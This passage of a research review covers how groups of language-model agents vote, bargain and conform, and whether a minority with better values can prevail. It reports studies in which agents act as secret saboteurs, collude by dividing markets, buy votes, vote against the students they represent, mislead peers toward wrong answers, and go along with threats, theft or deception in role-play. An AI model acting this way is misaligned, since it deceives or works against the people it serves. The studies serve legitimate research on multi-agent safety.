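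Unanimity also empowered outnumbered men. A lone man took 18.3 percent of the talking time under majority rule and 28.9 percent under unanimity, far more than an equal share. When women were in the majority, a woman was the most influential member, or tied for it, 73 percent of the time under majority rule but only 53 percent under unanimity. Unanimity increased speaking time by about the same amount for outnumbered men and women, but the men were already closer to an equal share under majority rule. Among AI systems, unanimity could likewise give either a lone A or a lone E a better hearing.

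Mendelberg and her co-authors argue that unanimity had this effect because it created an expectation that everyone should have a say. The veto power in the earlier examples was different, because the status quo determined what a member could gain by refusing. Here the researchers never told participants what would happen if they failed to agree, so no one could calculate the value of holding out. The participants were white Americans who mostly did not know one another, and the gender gap probably reflected the different status of men and women in society. AI systems may have no equivalent of that status, and they may not respond to unanimity as people do. But if they defer to members with a reputation for greater ability, a less prestigious system with better values could face a similar disadvantage.

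## What happens when language models bargain and vote?

Experimenters can also change only the decision rule in a group of language models. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives and told each to get the best payoff for its own group of people. One representative, the agenda setter, chose the only plan that went to a final vote by all three. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff, the status quo.

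### Majority rule hurt one party, and unanimity blocked most deals

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight possible plans, and exactly one was a compromise that left all three groups better off than the fallback. The agenda setter made an opening offer, the other two representatives replied with counteroffers, and the setter made a final offer. Ali ran the last stage of each game twice, once with the representatives' messages and once with only the plans they had named, which gave 24 final votes under each rule.

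Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each left one group with less than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The majority results fit Baron and Ferejohn's prediction that a proposer will make concessions for no more votes than it needs. In six other games, where the groups' interests were aligned, the best plan passed every time under both rules.

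Unanimity protected each group from a loss but did little to help the representatives find the compromise. Under unanimity, the setter put the compromise to a final vote only twice, and the other two representatives never named it in their counteroffers.

Ali then built a simpler game with four plans and had Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese model, play 60 games, a larger sample than before. Every plan needed all three votes to pass. The representative who stood to lose from the setter's favourite plan could publicly request a different one before the setter made its offer. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

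| Plan | Agenda setter | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| The fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| A second compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The requesting party asked for the plan that would give it 58 points. The setter instead offered the plan that would give itself 77 and the requesting party 33, nine points below the fallback. The setter and the third party voted yes, the requesting party voted no, and everyone received the fallback. Under majority rule, the plan would have passed with the same three votes.

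The setter would have done better for itself by offering the second compromise, which gave every voter a reason to accept and would have raised the setter's payoff from 41 to 57. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter, who knows what each voter will accept, would have offered it. The model could see everyone's payoffs and had a reminder that it needed three votes, yet it offered a plan that one voter had an obvious reason to reject. Someone who saw only the votes would blame the requesting party for blocking a deal, although that party had asked for a deal that helped everyone.

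In each of the 60 games, Ali ran two copies of the setter and showed one of them how many groups would gain from each plan, which the setter could have counted for itself. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 without the count to 31 with it, an increase of about 42 percentage points (uncertainty range 19 to 59). In the game above, however, the setter made the same losing offer even when it saw the count.

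The representatives always voted as instructed. Across both versions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the requesting party rejected all 83 that would have left it with fewer points. The failures came from the setter's proposals. Even 31 agreements in 60 games is no better than chance. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a setter choosing at random would have offered one of them half the time. A setter that accepted the other party's request would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games.

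The veto kept the requesting party at 42 points, and its own plan would have given it 58. A minority in that position would therefore gain more from the right to put its own plan to a vote than from a veto.

Better arithmetic would not always help such a minority. In a separate test without votes, Ali gave GPT-4.1 setters a similar count and told them to assume that voters back plans that benefit them and oppose plans that leave them worse off. Averaged over both rules, the setters became 32 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that paid them most among those with enough winners to pass. Under majority rule, a plan needs only two winners, so a setter that counts well can exploit the third party more reliably.

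In each study, a single model played all three roles, chose from a short fixed menu and knew every payoff. Ali tested the effect of the count on actual votes only under unanimity. The representatives pursued their own group's interest because they were instructed to, so the games do not show how selfish these models would be without that instruction.

### Knowing who is obstructing is not enough

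The representatives in Ali's study met once and had nothing to hide. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied five parties that negotiated 20 times in a row. The parties included a company, a privacy group and a couriers' guild, and one of the five secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each negotiation covered five issues, and a package settling all of them needed four of the five votes to pass. Each party had private priorities and a minimum it would accept. In every negotiation, at least seven possible packages met the minimum of all four honest parties.

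The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. After each game, the agents rated how far they trusted one another and carried the ratings into the next. In groups with two "hard bargainers", agents told to hold out for more than their minimum, the honest agents soon identified the saboteur, and by the fifth game they gave it their lowest rating in at least 82 percent of assessments. Yet the ratings alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements in any version of the experiment.

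Agreements did increase when the instructions also explained how to use the ratings, but the benefit depended on the model. In groups with one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose at most from 45.5 to 68.5 percent for Grok and from 36.5 to 52.5 percent for Gemini. With two hard bargainers, Grok's rate rose from 41.5 to 53.5 percent and Gemini's did not change significantly. When the researchers replaced the ratings with random numbers, the same instructions brought no significant improvement over having no ratings, so the agents had been using real information about one another.

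Good ratings were not enough because of the decision rule. A package needs four votes, so if the saboteur always votes no, all the others must accept it, which gives each of them a veto. In most of the failed games, a hard bargainer used that veto without realising it. With two hard bargainers, about 90 percent of Gemini's failures and up to 48 percent of Grok's included an offer that met every honest party's minimum but failed because the saboteur and one hard bargainer voted no. The bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but its reasoning showed in only 0.8 percent of cases that it recognised its own vote would decide the outcome.

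Prompts that lead a model through the strategy can help with mistakes such as failing to foresee a veto, as Ali's setters did, or failing to notice that it holds one, as these voters did. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 agents sorted themselves into teams with complementary skills. The agents reached a stable arrangement, where none would rather switch teams, 42 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 73 percent with one that walked them through comparing teams.

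Not all models have this weakness, either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in about 95 percent of Sarker and colleagues' games without any trust ratings, as long as they reasoned before answering. The researchers left both out of the main analysis because these models had so little room to improve. When GPT-5.4-Mini answered without reasoning first, it reached agreement in almost every game, but in about two-thirds of games at least one party accepted a package that was worse for that party than no deal.

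A high rate of agreement can mean that members give in too easily. There are signs of this in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared people with language models in a game of conquest that allows private, non-binding deals. The models accepted offers without a counteroffer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 56.3 percent for people, and were also more reliable partners. A minority of such systems might keep its promises but settle for less than it could get.

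A minority that does hold firm faces a different danger, which is that the others may mistake its principled refusals for sabotage. When Sarker and colleagues let agents choose their own grounds for trust, the agents put about three-quarters of the weight on consistency and willingness to compromise. When Gemini instead used a fixed list of criteria, most of the votes it cast on offers from parties it distrusted were on offers from honest hard bargainers, not the saboteur. If E kept rejecting every package that included little checking, the other four systems might likewise treat it as an obstructer and stop considering its proposals.

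### Votes for points and votes for tokens

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave ten open-source models no position to defend, whereas both experiments above assigned each agent its preferences. In each round, every model proposed and justified a law to deal with a dilemma, such as who is responsible for a self-driving car's collision, then voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, or 5 if it tied. The models played five rounds on each of four dilemmas and could see all earlier proposals, votes and scores.

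The researchers compared mixed groups, in which ten different models took part, with uniform groups of five copies of one model.

| Behaviour | Mixed groups | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for own proposal | 3% (Gemma 3) to 44% (Llama 3) | As high as 87% (Llama 2) and 74% (Qwen 3) |
| Returned a vote received in the previous round | 16% | 45% |
| Changed its vote from one round to the next | 72% | 43% |
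| Moved into or out of the winning side | 39% | 36% |

Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity makes models less self-absorbed, but their mixed groups were twice as large, which weakens the comparison. A model that voted at random would choose itself 20 percent of the time in a group of five and 10 percent in a group of ten, and would also reciprocate votes more often in the smaller group. Chance cannot explain a self-voting rate of 87 percent, but the scoring might. If all five copies vote for themselves, they tie and get 5 points each, while a clear winner gets 10 and the other four get nothing. Mixed groups had the same incentive, though copies that reason alike may find it easier to arrive at such a tie. The difference in how often agents switched sides was small compared with the variation among individual agents.

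Some models were much better than others at winning votes. In the mixed groups, 90 of 120 rounds had a clear winner, so ten equally persuasive models would have won about nine each. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. So a minority's influence may depend heavily on which model it runs on. But the study measured only whether proposals were popular, not whether they were good laws, and agents with no position of their own lost nothing by changing their votes.

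In a Stanford class, 30 undergraduates each taught an AI agent their political views in conversation. The agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then voted on ten real shareholder proposals on which the students had already given their own answers. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), which the class's instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, reports that the agents matched their students 62 percent of the time on average, when guessing would have matched about half. Two agents matched on all ten proposals. One of the students who taught them had asked for the hardest questions the agent could think of, and the other had told his agent to argue with him.

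The class then put the agents into a legislature to decide the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes, and the software enforced every deal. Agents often paid others who were already going to vote their way. That can make sense as protection against a rival buyer, but the essay reports no evidence that the agents reasoned this way.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the proceeds on the other two, much as E gave up computing time in return for more checking. According to the essay, this may have been a fluke. Another agent voted against its student on every proposal, and a third changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most.

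The paper suggests that the agents bargained badly partly because nothing was at stake. Real legislators have voters, careers, money and convictions to consider, but the agents' tokens had no use outside the game, so an agent lost nothing by wasting them. The agents also knew roughly how their students would vote but seldom how strongly they felt, and an agent cannot trade well without knowing what its student would give up.

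Missing stakes are probably only part of the explanation. The essay suggests that the agents may also not have understood whose vote mattered, and the other experiments support this. Ali's setters were given exact payoffs and told to maximise them, but they still made offers that were bound to fail. Those payoffs were also only points in a game, so neither experiment shows how a model would bargain over something it valued. The class ran its legislature only once, and many of its features could have affected the result, so its odd episodes are more useful as ideas for experiments than as evidence about AI legislatures in general.

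### Rules in the prompt and rules with force

Changing the institution might improve behaviour even if the members stay the same. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a society of 17 agents over ten legislative sessions. The agents were ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, and three others, including a prime minister and a mediator. The main actors ran on DeepSeek-R1. They played characters with traumatic pasts, fears and hidden aims, and faced crises such as a 40 percent budget shortfall.

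The researchers compared a minimal charter with a fuller one, which told legislators and ministers to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. In one version, an AI mediator also drafted compromises.

| Average result | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter and mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index (higher means more self-serving) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
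| Change in citizens' welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The fuller charter halved the index, and the mediator halved it again. Srinivasan and Patapati take this as evidence that good institutions can align a society of AI systems. But a program calculated the index by searching the agents' speeches and bills for certain kinds of language, such as calls to bypass the legislature or ban the opposition from a debate. The charter was part of the legislators' and ministers' instructions, so it may have changed how they talked more than what they were trying to do. Each version was also run only a few times.

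A deeper problem with calling the charter an institution is that it instructed those in power to care about minorities and the public, which amounts to giving them better values. It did not limit what selfish agents could do. The index also did not measure whether the laws came any closer to what the minority parties wanted.

Agents may respond differently to a rule that is enforced. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested agents that sold goods in simulated markets and could collude by dividing the markets among themselves. The agents colluded less when a system enforced the rules as they traded than when they had no rules or only a prompt prohibiting collusion.

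Groups that write their own rules may not choose to enforce them. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let six copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B adopt rules by majority vote every ten turns. In one of their three games, each agent chose how many tokens to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared out equally. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each agent did better by keeping its tokens. Agents could pay to punish one another. In 30 runs across the three games, no group proposed a rule that its members should pay to punish those who held back. One typical rule set a 5 percent penalty for low contributions, but such rules relied on members to comply voluntarily.

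A separate search program tried many sets of rules and did find the punishment rule. When the researchers imposed the program's rules, groups in the pool game scored 0.47 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, compared with 0.38 for groups that made their own. The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the game so that contributions lost value in the pool. The imposed rules still forced agents to contribute, and groups under them scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for self-governing groups.

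The first result is discouraging for a minority with better values, because a majority may agree to the minority's principles and then not enforce them. The second is a reason for designers to be cautious about imposing those principles from outside, because a rule that suits today's conditions can do harm when conditions change. However, all of these agents were copies of one model, and a mixed group might be more willing to punish violations.

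### Recreating a real coalition

The results of these simulations could not be compared with a real decision. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. In the real talks, the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld formed a minimal winning coalition with 70 of the 124 seats in parliament.

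The researchers trained the model Gemma 3 further on each party's manifesto so that it would argue as that party instead of giving neutral answers. Each agent could also look up passages from its manifesto during the talks. The N-VA version of the model served as formateur, the negotiator who leads coalition talks and drafts the agreement. The talks covered 22 policy areas in four rounds, and the researchers ran the simulation three times.

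They then traced each provision of the final agreement back to the manifestos. A party earned three points for a promise that appeared unchanged, two points for a promise that appeared in weaker form, and one point for contributing to a merged proposal.

| Party | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| CD&V | 27.1% | 31.8% |
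| Open Vld | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The two junior partners had more influence than their seats alone would suggest, as one would expect if the government needed both. The scoring may exaggerate this, since every party that contributed to a merged proposal got a point for it. The researchers did not score influence on the real agreement in the same way, so the table cannot show whether the simulated N-VA conceded more than the real one did.

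About 46 percent of the simulated provisions matched the real agreement at least partly, but only 10 percent matched it fully. The matches are weak evidence that the simulated negotiation was realistic, because the real parties also started from their manifestos, and provisions copied straight from those documents might match about as often. Gemma 3 also dates from 2025, so its original training data may have included the 2019 agreement. About 22 percent of the provisions had no source in the manifestos or the parties' opening positions, and many of the mismatches were invented budgets, percentages and deadlines. The researchers chose the three parties in advance, so the simulation did not test which coalition would form.

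The researchers mention in passing that, in early tests, they used an ordinary version of the model as formateur and told it how much voting power each party had. It still favoured the moderate parties, while the formateur with N-VA's training gave the parties influence closer to their voting power. This may be the most useful finding for AI panels, because it shows that a chair can have a leaning even if nobody has trained it to take sides. This chair's leaning would have worked against a minority far from the centre, whether that minority's values were better or worse.

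### Can a role stand in for a system's own values?

The untuned formateur shows a problem with nearly all of these experiments. The researchers want to know how systems with different values would behave together, but they usually tell one model to play several parts, and the model keeps its own dispositions in each one.

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much playing a character changes a model's decisions. They had six models play the characters in 40 stories, each starting partway through the plot. At 3,846 decisions, they compared what the model did in character with what it did when given only the facts of the situation, without the character's personality. About three times in four, the choice the model made without the personality was one the character could have made. The personality demonstrably changed how forcefully the model acted in fewer than one decision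 in five.

When a model and its character diverged, the model was usually more cautious. Only seven of 240 simulated stories ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill. The models still described their characters' traits and relationships accurately in interviews, so a model can get its role right when questioned and still act mostly as itself. Roles did have some effect, because five of the six models usually went along when a character called for threats, theft or deception.

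In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 characters from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had three models play them in about 4,000 conversations. More than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 percent drifted away from them later. Low drift in a simulated debate therefore doesn't prove that the assigned values are robust, because the model may have been expressing its own values throughout.

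The gap also appears in single choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models were better at identifying the action that expressed a given value than at choosing it while playing someone who held that value. The drop was small, averaging 3.9 percent for the worst model, Gemini. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) found that models' predictions of how people would behave often did not match how the same models behaved when playing those people.

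These findings suggest that role-play makes groups look more agreeable than they would be if their members really held different values. If one cautious model plays A, B, C, D and E, all five share its caution, and E may give way sooner than a system trained to care about checking. Instructions can also make groups look less agreeable. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated 13 actors in AI policy, and none of the 77 coalitions they formed crossed the divide between the United States and China. When the researchers told the agents to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did. The original split may have come more from the agents' roles than from any judgement about which partners were worth having.

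Results about procedure should carry over to systems with their own values better than results about character. In Ali's Qwen games, the requesting party voted in line with its payoffs every time, so the agenda setter's power and the limits of the veto did not depend on why it wanted those payoffs. A system that held the same preferences as its own would face the same choice between 33 and 42 points. But how long it would hold out, whether an argument could change its mind and whether it would break a promise depend on how deeply it holds its values.

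Training models to hold different values comes closer to a population whose values really differ than prompting them does. *Open Character Training* (2025) gave models characters by different methods, then told the models to drop them. Characters that came only from instructions often collapsed into a generic helpful assistant, while those that came from further training held up better. The trained party agents in *Digital Pantheon* are therefore more convincing partisans than the prompted characters in *Democracy-in-Silico*, although nobody has tested whether they would stay loyal under determined persuasion.

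Researchers can also study the models' own judgements, without assigning them roles. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, first alone and then in discussions of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help more people, all six found the harm more acceptable in a group than alone. Because discussion shifted every model in the same direction, a group could settle on a position that none of its members would have chosen at the start. In the voting model, by contrast, the outcome is always some member's ideal point.

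A direct test of a minority's influence would use models that already differ. Claude, Gemini and Grok models respond differently to thousands of tested dilemmas, so an experimenter could pick cases where one of them is closest to an agreed outside standard and let the group decide without assigning any model a preference. Repeating the cases with that model replaced by another would show how much it had moderated the group's decisions.

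## Do AI systems follow the majority, and can a firm minority turn them?

When AI systems converge on one choice without a vote or a deal, the outcome depends heavily on conformity. To conform is to change one's stated choice toward what most others have chosen, without new evidence. If members conform easily, a majority can get a minority with better values to switch before anyone votes. But a few members that never change position might also lead the rest to their choice.

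### How a group gets stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strongly nine models follow a majority, including versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Gemini and GPT. In the main simulations, 50 copies of one model each supported one of two opinions, such as "pro-UN" or "anti-UN". A program picked one agent at random, showed it what the other 49 supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support, then repeated this with another agent. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory, even of their own last answer. The researchers tested 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political and a few trivial, such as cats and dogs.

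They described the state of the group by m, the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the total. An even split gives m = 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For almost every model and pair, the chance that the next agent would support the first opinion closely followed one formula:

P(m) = (tanh[b(m + h)] + 1)/2

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, b is how strongly the majority influences the model, and h is the model's own leaning toward the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, where each atom tends to line up with its neighbours and with any outside magnetic field.

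The table gives the chances when b is 2, for a weak leaning and a stronger one. These values are chosen for illustration.

| Share now supporting the first opinion | Chance the next agent supports it (h = 0.1) | Chance the next agent supports it (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 70% | 88% | 94% |

With the weak leaning, each agent in an evenly split group has a 60 percent chance of choosing the first opinion, so support for it grows to about 99 percent. If only 30 percent support the first opinion at the start, each agent has a 23 percent chance of choosing it, and support shrinks to about 4 percent. The starting level of support above which it grows rather than shrinks is close to 40 percent. A group can therefore stay with the second opinion for a very long time even though every member leans toward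 the first.

With the stronger leaning, the chance is always higher than the current share until nearly everyone agrees, so the group reaches the first opinion from any start. The leaning at which the trap disappears follows from the formula. A large group stops moving where m = tanh[b(m + h)]. The trap vanishes when the S-shaped curve only touches the line it used to cross, which happens where the curve's slope, b(1 − m²), equals 1. Solving for h gives the largest leaning against which a group can still get stuck:

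h* = √(1 − 1/b) − arctanh(√(1 − 1/b))/b

This limit is 0.14 when b is 1.5, 0.27 when b is 2 and 0.43 when b is 3. If b is 1 or less, there is no trap. When members conform more readily, an unlucky start can override a stronger leaning.

One such trap appeared when copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Evenly split groups consistently moved to self-identification, but when 45 of the 50 agents began on the other side, nearly every group stayed there. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels reached renewable energy from every starting split. According to the fitted values, groups of this Gemma model could get trapped on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then started groups of each model from lopsided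 positions on 20 random pairs, and the formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start. That opinion need not be worse by any outside standard. The experiment probably overstates how much agents would conform in a real discussion, because the agents had only a list of opinions and their own leaning to go on, and the researchers turned off or minimized the models' reasoning. Rewording the prompt preserved the shape of the curve but could move a pair into or out of the trapped region. Larger groups, of up to 500 agents, tended to show weaker leanings and an equal or stronger pull from the majority, so they may get stuck more easily.

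In the voting examples, the members' ideal points, the procedure and the status quo determined the result. Here the members' first statements also matter. A population could keep a bad policy that none of its members would have chosen if their first statements had been evenly split. A system that argued for the better policy would then be in the minority, even though every other member leaned toward that policy too.

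### How many allies a model needs

Most of those opinions were on questions with no correct answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested conformity on questions that had one, such as science questions and logic puzzles, by adapting a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. Asch's participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When everyone before them had given the same obviously wrong answer, they gave it too about 32 percent of the time.

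Twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) first answered each question alone. When a model was right, the researchers showed it the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers, then asked it again. On average, the models switched to that answer 13.3 percent of the time.

A single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity among Asch's participants to about 5.5 percent. Among the models, an ally made no clear difference on average, but the effect differed by model size. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer.

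| Correct peers out of seven | Small models (up to 4 billion) | Medium models (7 to 14 billion) | Large models (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models resisted the wrong answer more with each additional peer that answered correctly. Small and medium models changed little until the correct peers approached a majority, and largely abandoned the wrong answer only once it was outnumbered. There were only two small models and four large ones, so the figures could easily differ with other models. Size seemed to matter mainly because larger models were more likely to answer correctly on their own, and models generally conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for them. Telling the models to reason before answering halved their conformity,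 to 6.7 percent, and made small models respond more gradually to additional correct peers.

De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, with larger models in each family tending to follow the majority more closely. The two results are compatible if capable models rely on their own knowledge when they have it and on the list of opinions when they have little else. Disputes about values may be more like the second case, so a minority with better values should not expect more capable models to be more independent.

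Peers that argue can be harder to resist than peers that only state an answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), Ko, Shin and colleagues had one model make a final decision after reading answers and reasons from five others, some of which they had secretly told to argue for a wrong answer. Most deciding models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three. It also fell when the misleading peers ran on more capable models or wrote longer arguments. So a small minority can gain influence by being more capable or arguing at greater length, whether or not it is right. Being right may help it less than one would hope. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which agreement among wrong peers did more harm than agreement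 among correct peers did good.

Soffer and colleagues did not test the most advanced models, but those conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested moved readily toward answers close to its own and hardly at all toward distant ones. Ten peers often had no more effect than five. The paper suggests that a group could lead such a model a long way through a series of small, plausible steps. In the budget example, E would therefore do better to argue first for raising checking from 30 percent to 35 than to demand 90 at once. The same approach would help A equally if it wanted to cut checking.

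### Which peers a model trusts

Soffer and colleagues also told models which group their peers belonged to. When a model was told that the seven wrong peers came from its own family, such as Llama or Qwen, its conformity rose from 13.3 to 16.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the peers supposedly came from the GPT family, conformity fell to 6.9 percent. The clearer effect was therefore that models conformed less to outsiders. Meaningless labels reduced conformity at least as much, with a model in "Group Blue" following a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2 percent of the time. All the labels named families or groups, so the experiment does not show how a model would treat exact copies of itself.

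This distrust can lead models to reject a dissenter who is right. When six wrong peers shared the model's family and the one correct peer was an outsider, conformity rose to 21.6 percent, above the level with no ally. Safety labels had an even larger effect, although the models could not check whether they were true. When the wrong majority was labeled safety-aligned or safety-audited and the correct peer was not, models adopted the wrong answer 35.8 percent of the time.

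On a panel from several developers, a system with better values might therefore lose support simply because the others see it as an outsider. Hiding the members' identities would remove that cue, and the ophthalmology councils did this by anonymising answers. Group labels also lost most of their effect when models reasoned before answering. An outsider then no longer significantly strengthened a wrong majority from the model's own group, and an ally from the model's own group helped it resist a wrong majority of outsiders.

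### Why a bigger group may choose differently

A group's choice can differ from its members' individual choices even if they all run on the same model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* using the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its recent meetings. The agents do not know that they belong to a larger population, according to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. The article has since appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

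The researchers used four models and eleven pairs of words chosen because they often reveal bias. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible recent history, then had simulated agents choose words according to those probabilities. After interacting, some groups of 24 strengthened a preference that single agents already had, while others developed a strong preference where single agents had none. A few groups settled on the word that single agents were less likely to choose.

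Before meeting any others, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Repeated meetings can favour the word an agent first avoided if failed matches make it give up the other word more readily. Single Qwen, Phi, GPT and Llama agents had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

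Chance mattered less as groups grew. In small groups, a word that gained an early lead by chance could spread to everyone. Such leads averaged out as groups got larger, and beyond a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about ten thousand for another. When GPT agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 percent in the smallest groups to 100 percent in the largest.

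Testing each member separately is therefore a poor way to predict what a population will do, and testing a small group may also mislead. In the naming game, however, agents earn points only for agreeing, and it doesn't matter which word they agree on. A system that cared about the outcome would have a reason to hold out.

The agents within each of these groups were alike, so none could be more influential than another. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed different models in the same game and found that the stronger model's choice usually became the convention. No word was better than another, so correctness does not explain the stronger model's influence. A minority that runs on a stronger model could have the same advantage whatever its values.

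### When the truth can help

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) compared questions on which members can check each other's answers with political ones, using 9,600 simulated communities, most with 32 agents. Each community ran on one of four fairly small models. On mathematics problems with two possible answers, each agent had seen the solution to a different problem, so their expertise varied. On political statements, each agent played a person with a particular background and outlook. The agents exchanged short messages with reasons over eight rounds and could change their minds after each round.

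Some communities kept their initial majority, while others started without a clear majority or moved away from the one they had. For two of the models, an initial majority weakened or reversed in 11 to 12 percent of communities. On mathematics problems, communities of all four models moved from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse. The researchers fitted a formula much like that of De Marzo and colleagues, in which an agent's choice depends on its own leaning and the influence of its neighbours. In the fitted formula, agents that currently held the correct answer had more influence than agents that held the wrong one, so a correct minority could have more influence than its size alone would give it.

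On the political statements, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. No answer counted as correct, so the drift is not evidence that the agents found better reasons. El and colleagues attribute it to leanings in the underlying models. If a minority's values matched such a leaning, the group would move toward the minority's position, and the minority might mistake this for successful persuasion.

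Correct answers don't reliably prevail, even on factual questions. In Kota's prediction-market experiment, debate made a group of models less accurate. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that, for four of its eight models, the population confidently adopted false claims. *Who Is the Influencer?* describes research that may explain why correct answers prevail only sometimes. Teams of mixed models beat their best member when correct reasoning was easy to recognise, but when it was hard to recognise, plausible wrong reasoning crowded it out.

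A correct minority also has to speak up. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) modelled teams choosing between a correct and an incorrect option, whose agents sometimes withheld disagreement with those around them. If most agents began with the wrong answer, discussion led the team to the correct one only when agents seldom withheld dissent.

Usually no proof can settle a disagreement about values. In the budget example, E might persuade the others with evidence they could examine that checking prevents expensive failures. But if they already agree on the facts and care less about safety, E has no comparable evidence to show them.

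### What happened when models debated moral dilemmas

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five different models discuss 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The car must harm one of two groups that might differ in age, number or species. The dilemmas follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million choices from people around the world. The models voted privately, read one another's reasons and then debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous on 364 dilemmas at the start and on 947 by the end.

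The researchers compared how much each feature, such as being young or being human, affected the models' choices and people's choices. The average gap between models and people was 0.209 for the models' private votes and 0.315 for the groups' decisions. For instance, people generally save humans over animals but make exceptions, whereas the groups moved close to always saving the humans. On gender and age, however, the groups' decisions were somewhat closer to people's choices than the private votes were.

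Members that began in the minority usually gave in. With other factors held equal, their odds of changing their vote were about 27 times those of members that began in the majority. The table shows the effect on each model.

| Model | Gap from human choices before debate | Gap after debate | Dilemmas in which it changed its vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.111 | 0.320 | 34.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.277 | 0.315 | 10.1% |
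| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.310 | 0.315 | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek | 0.313 | 0.305 | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.373 | 0.308 | 26.6% |

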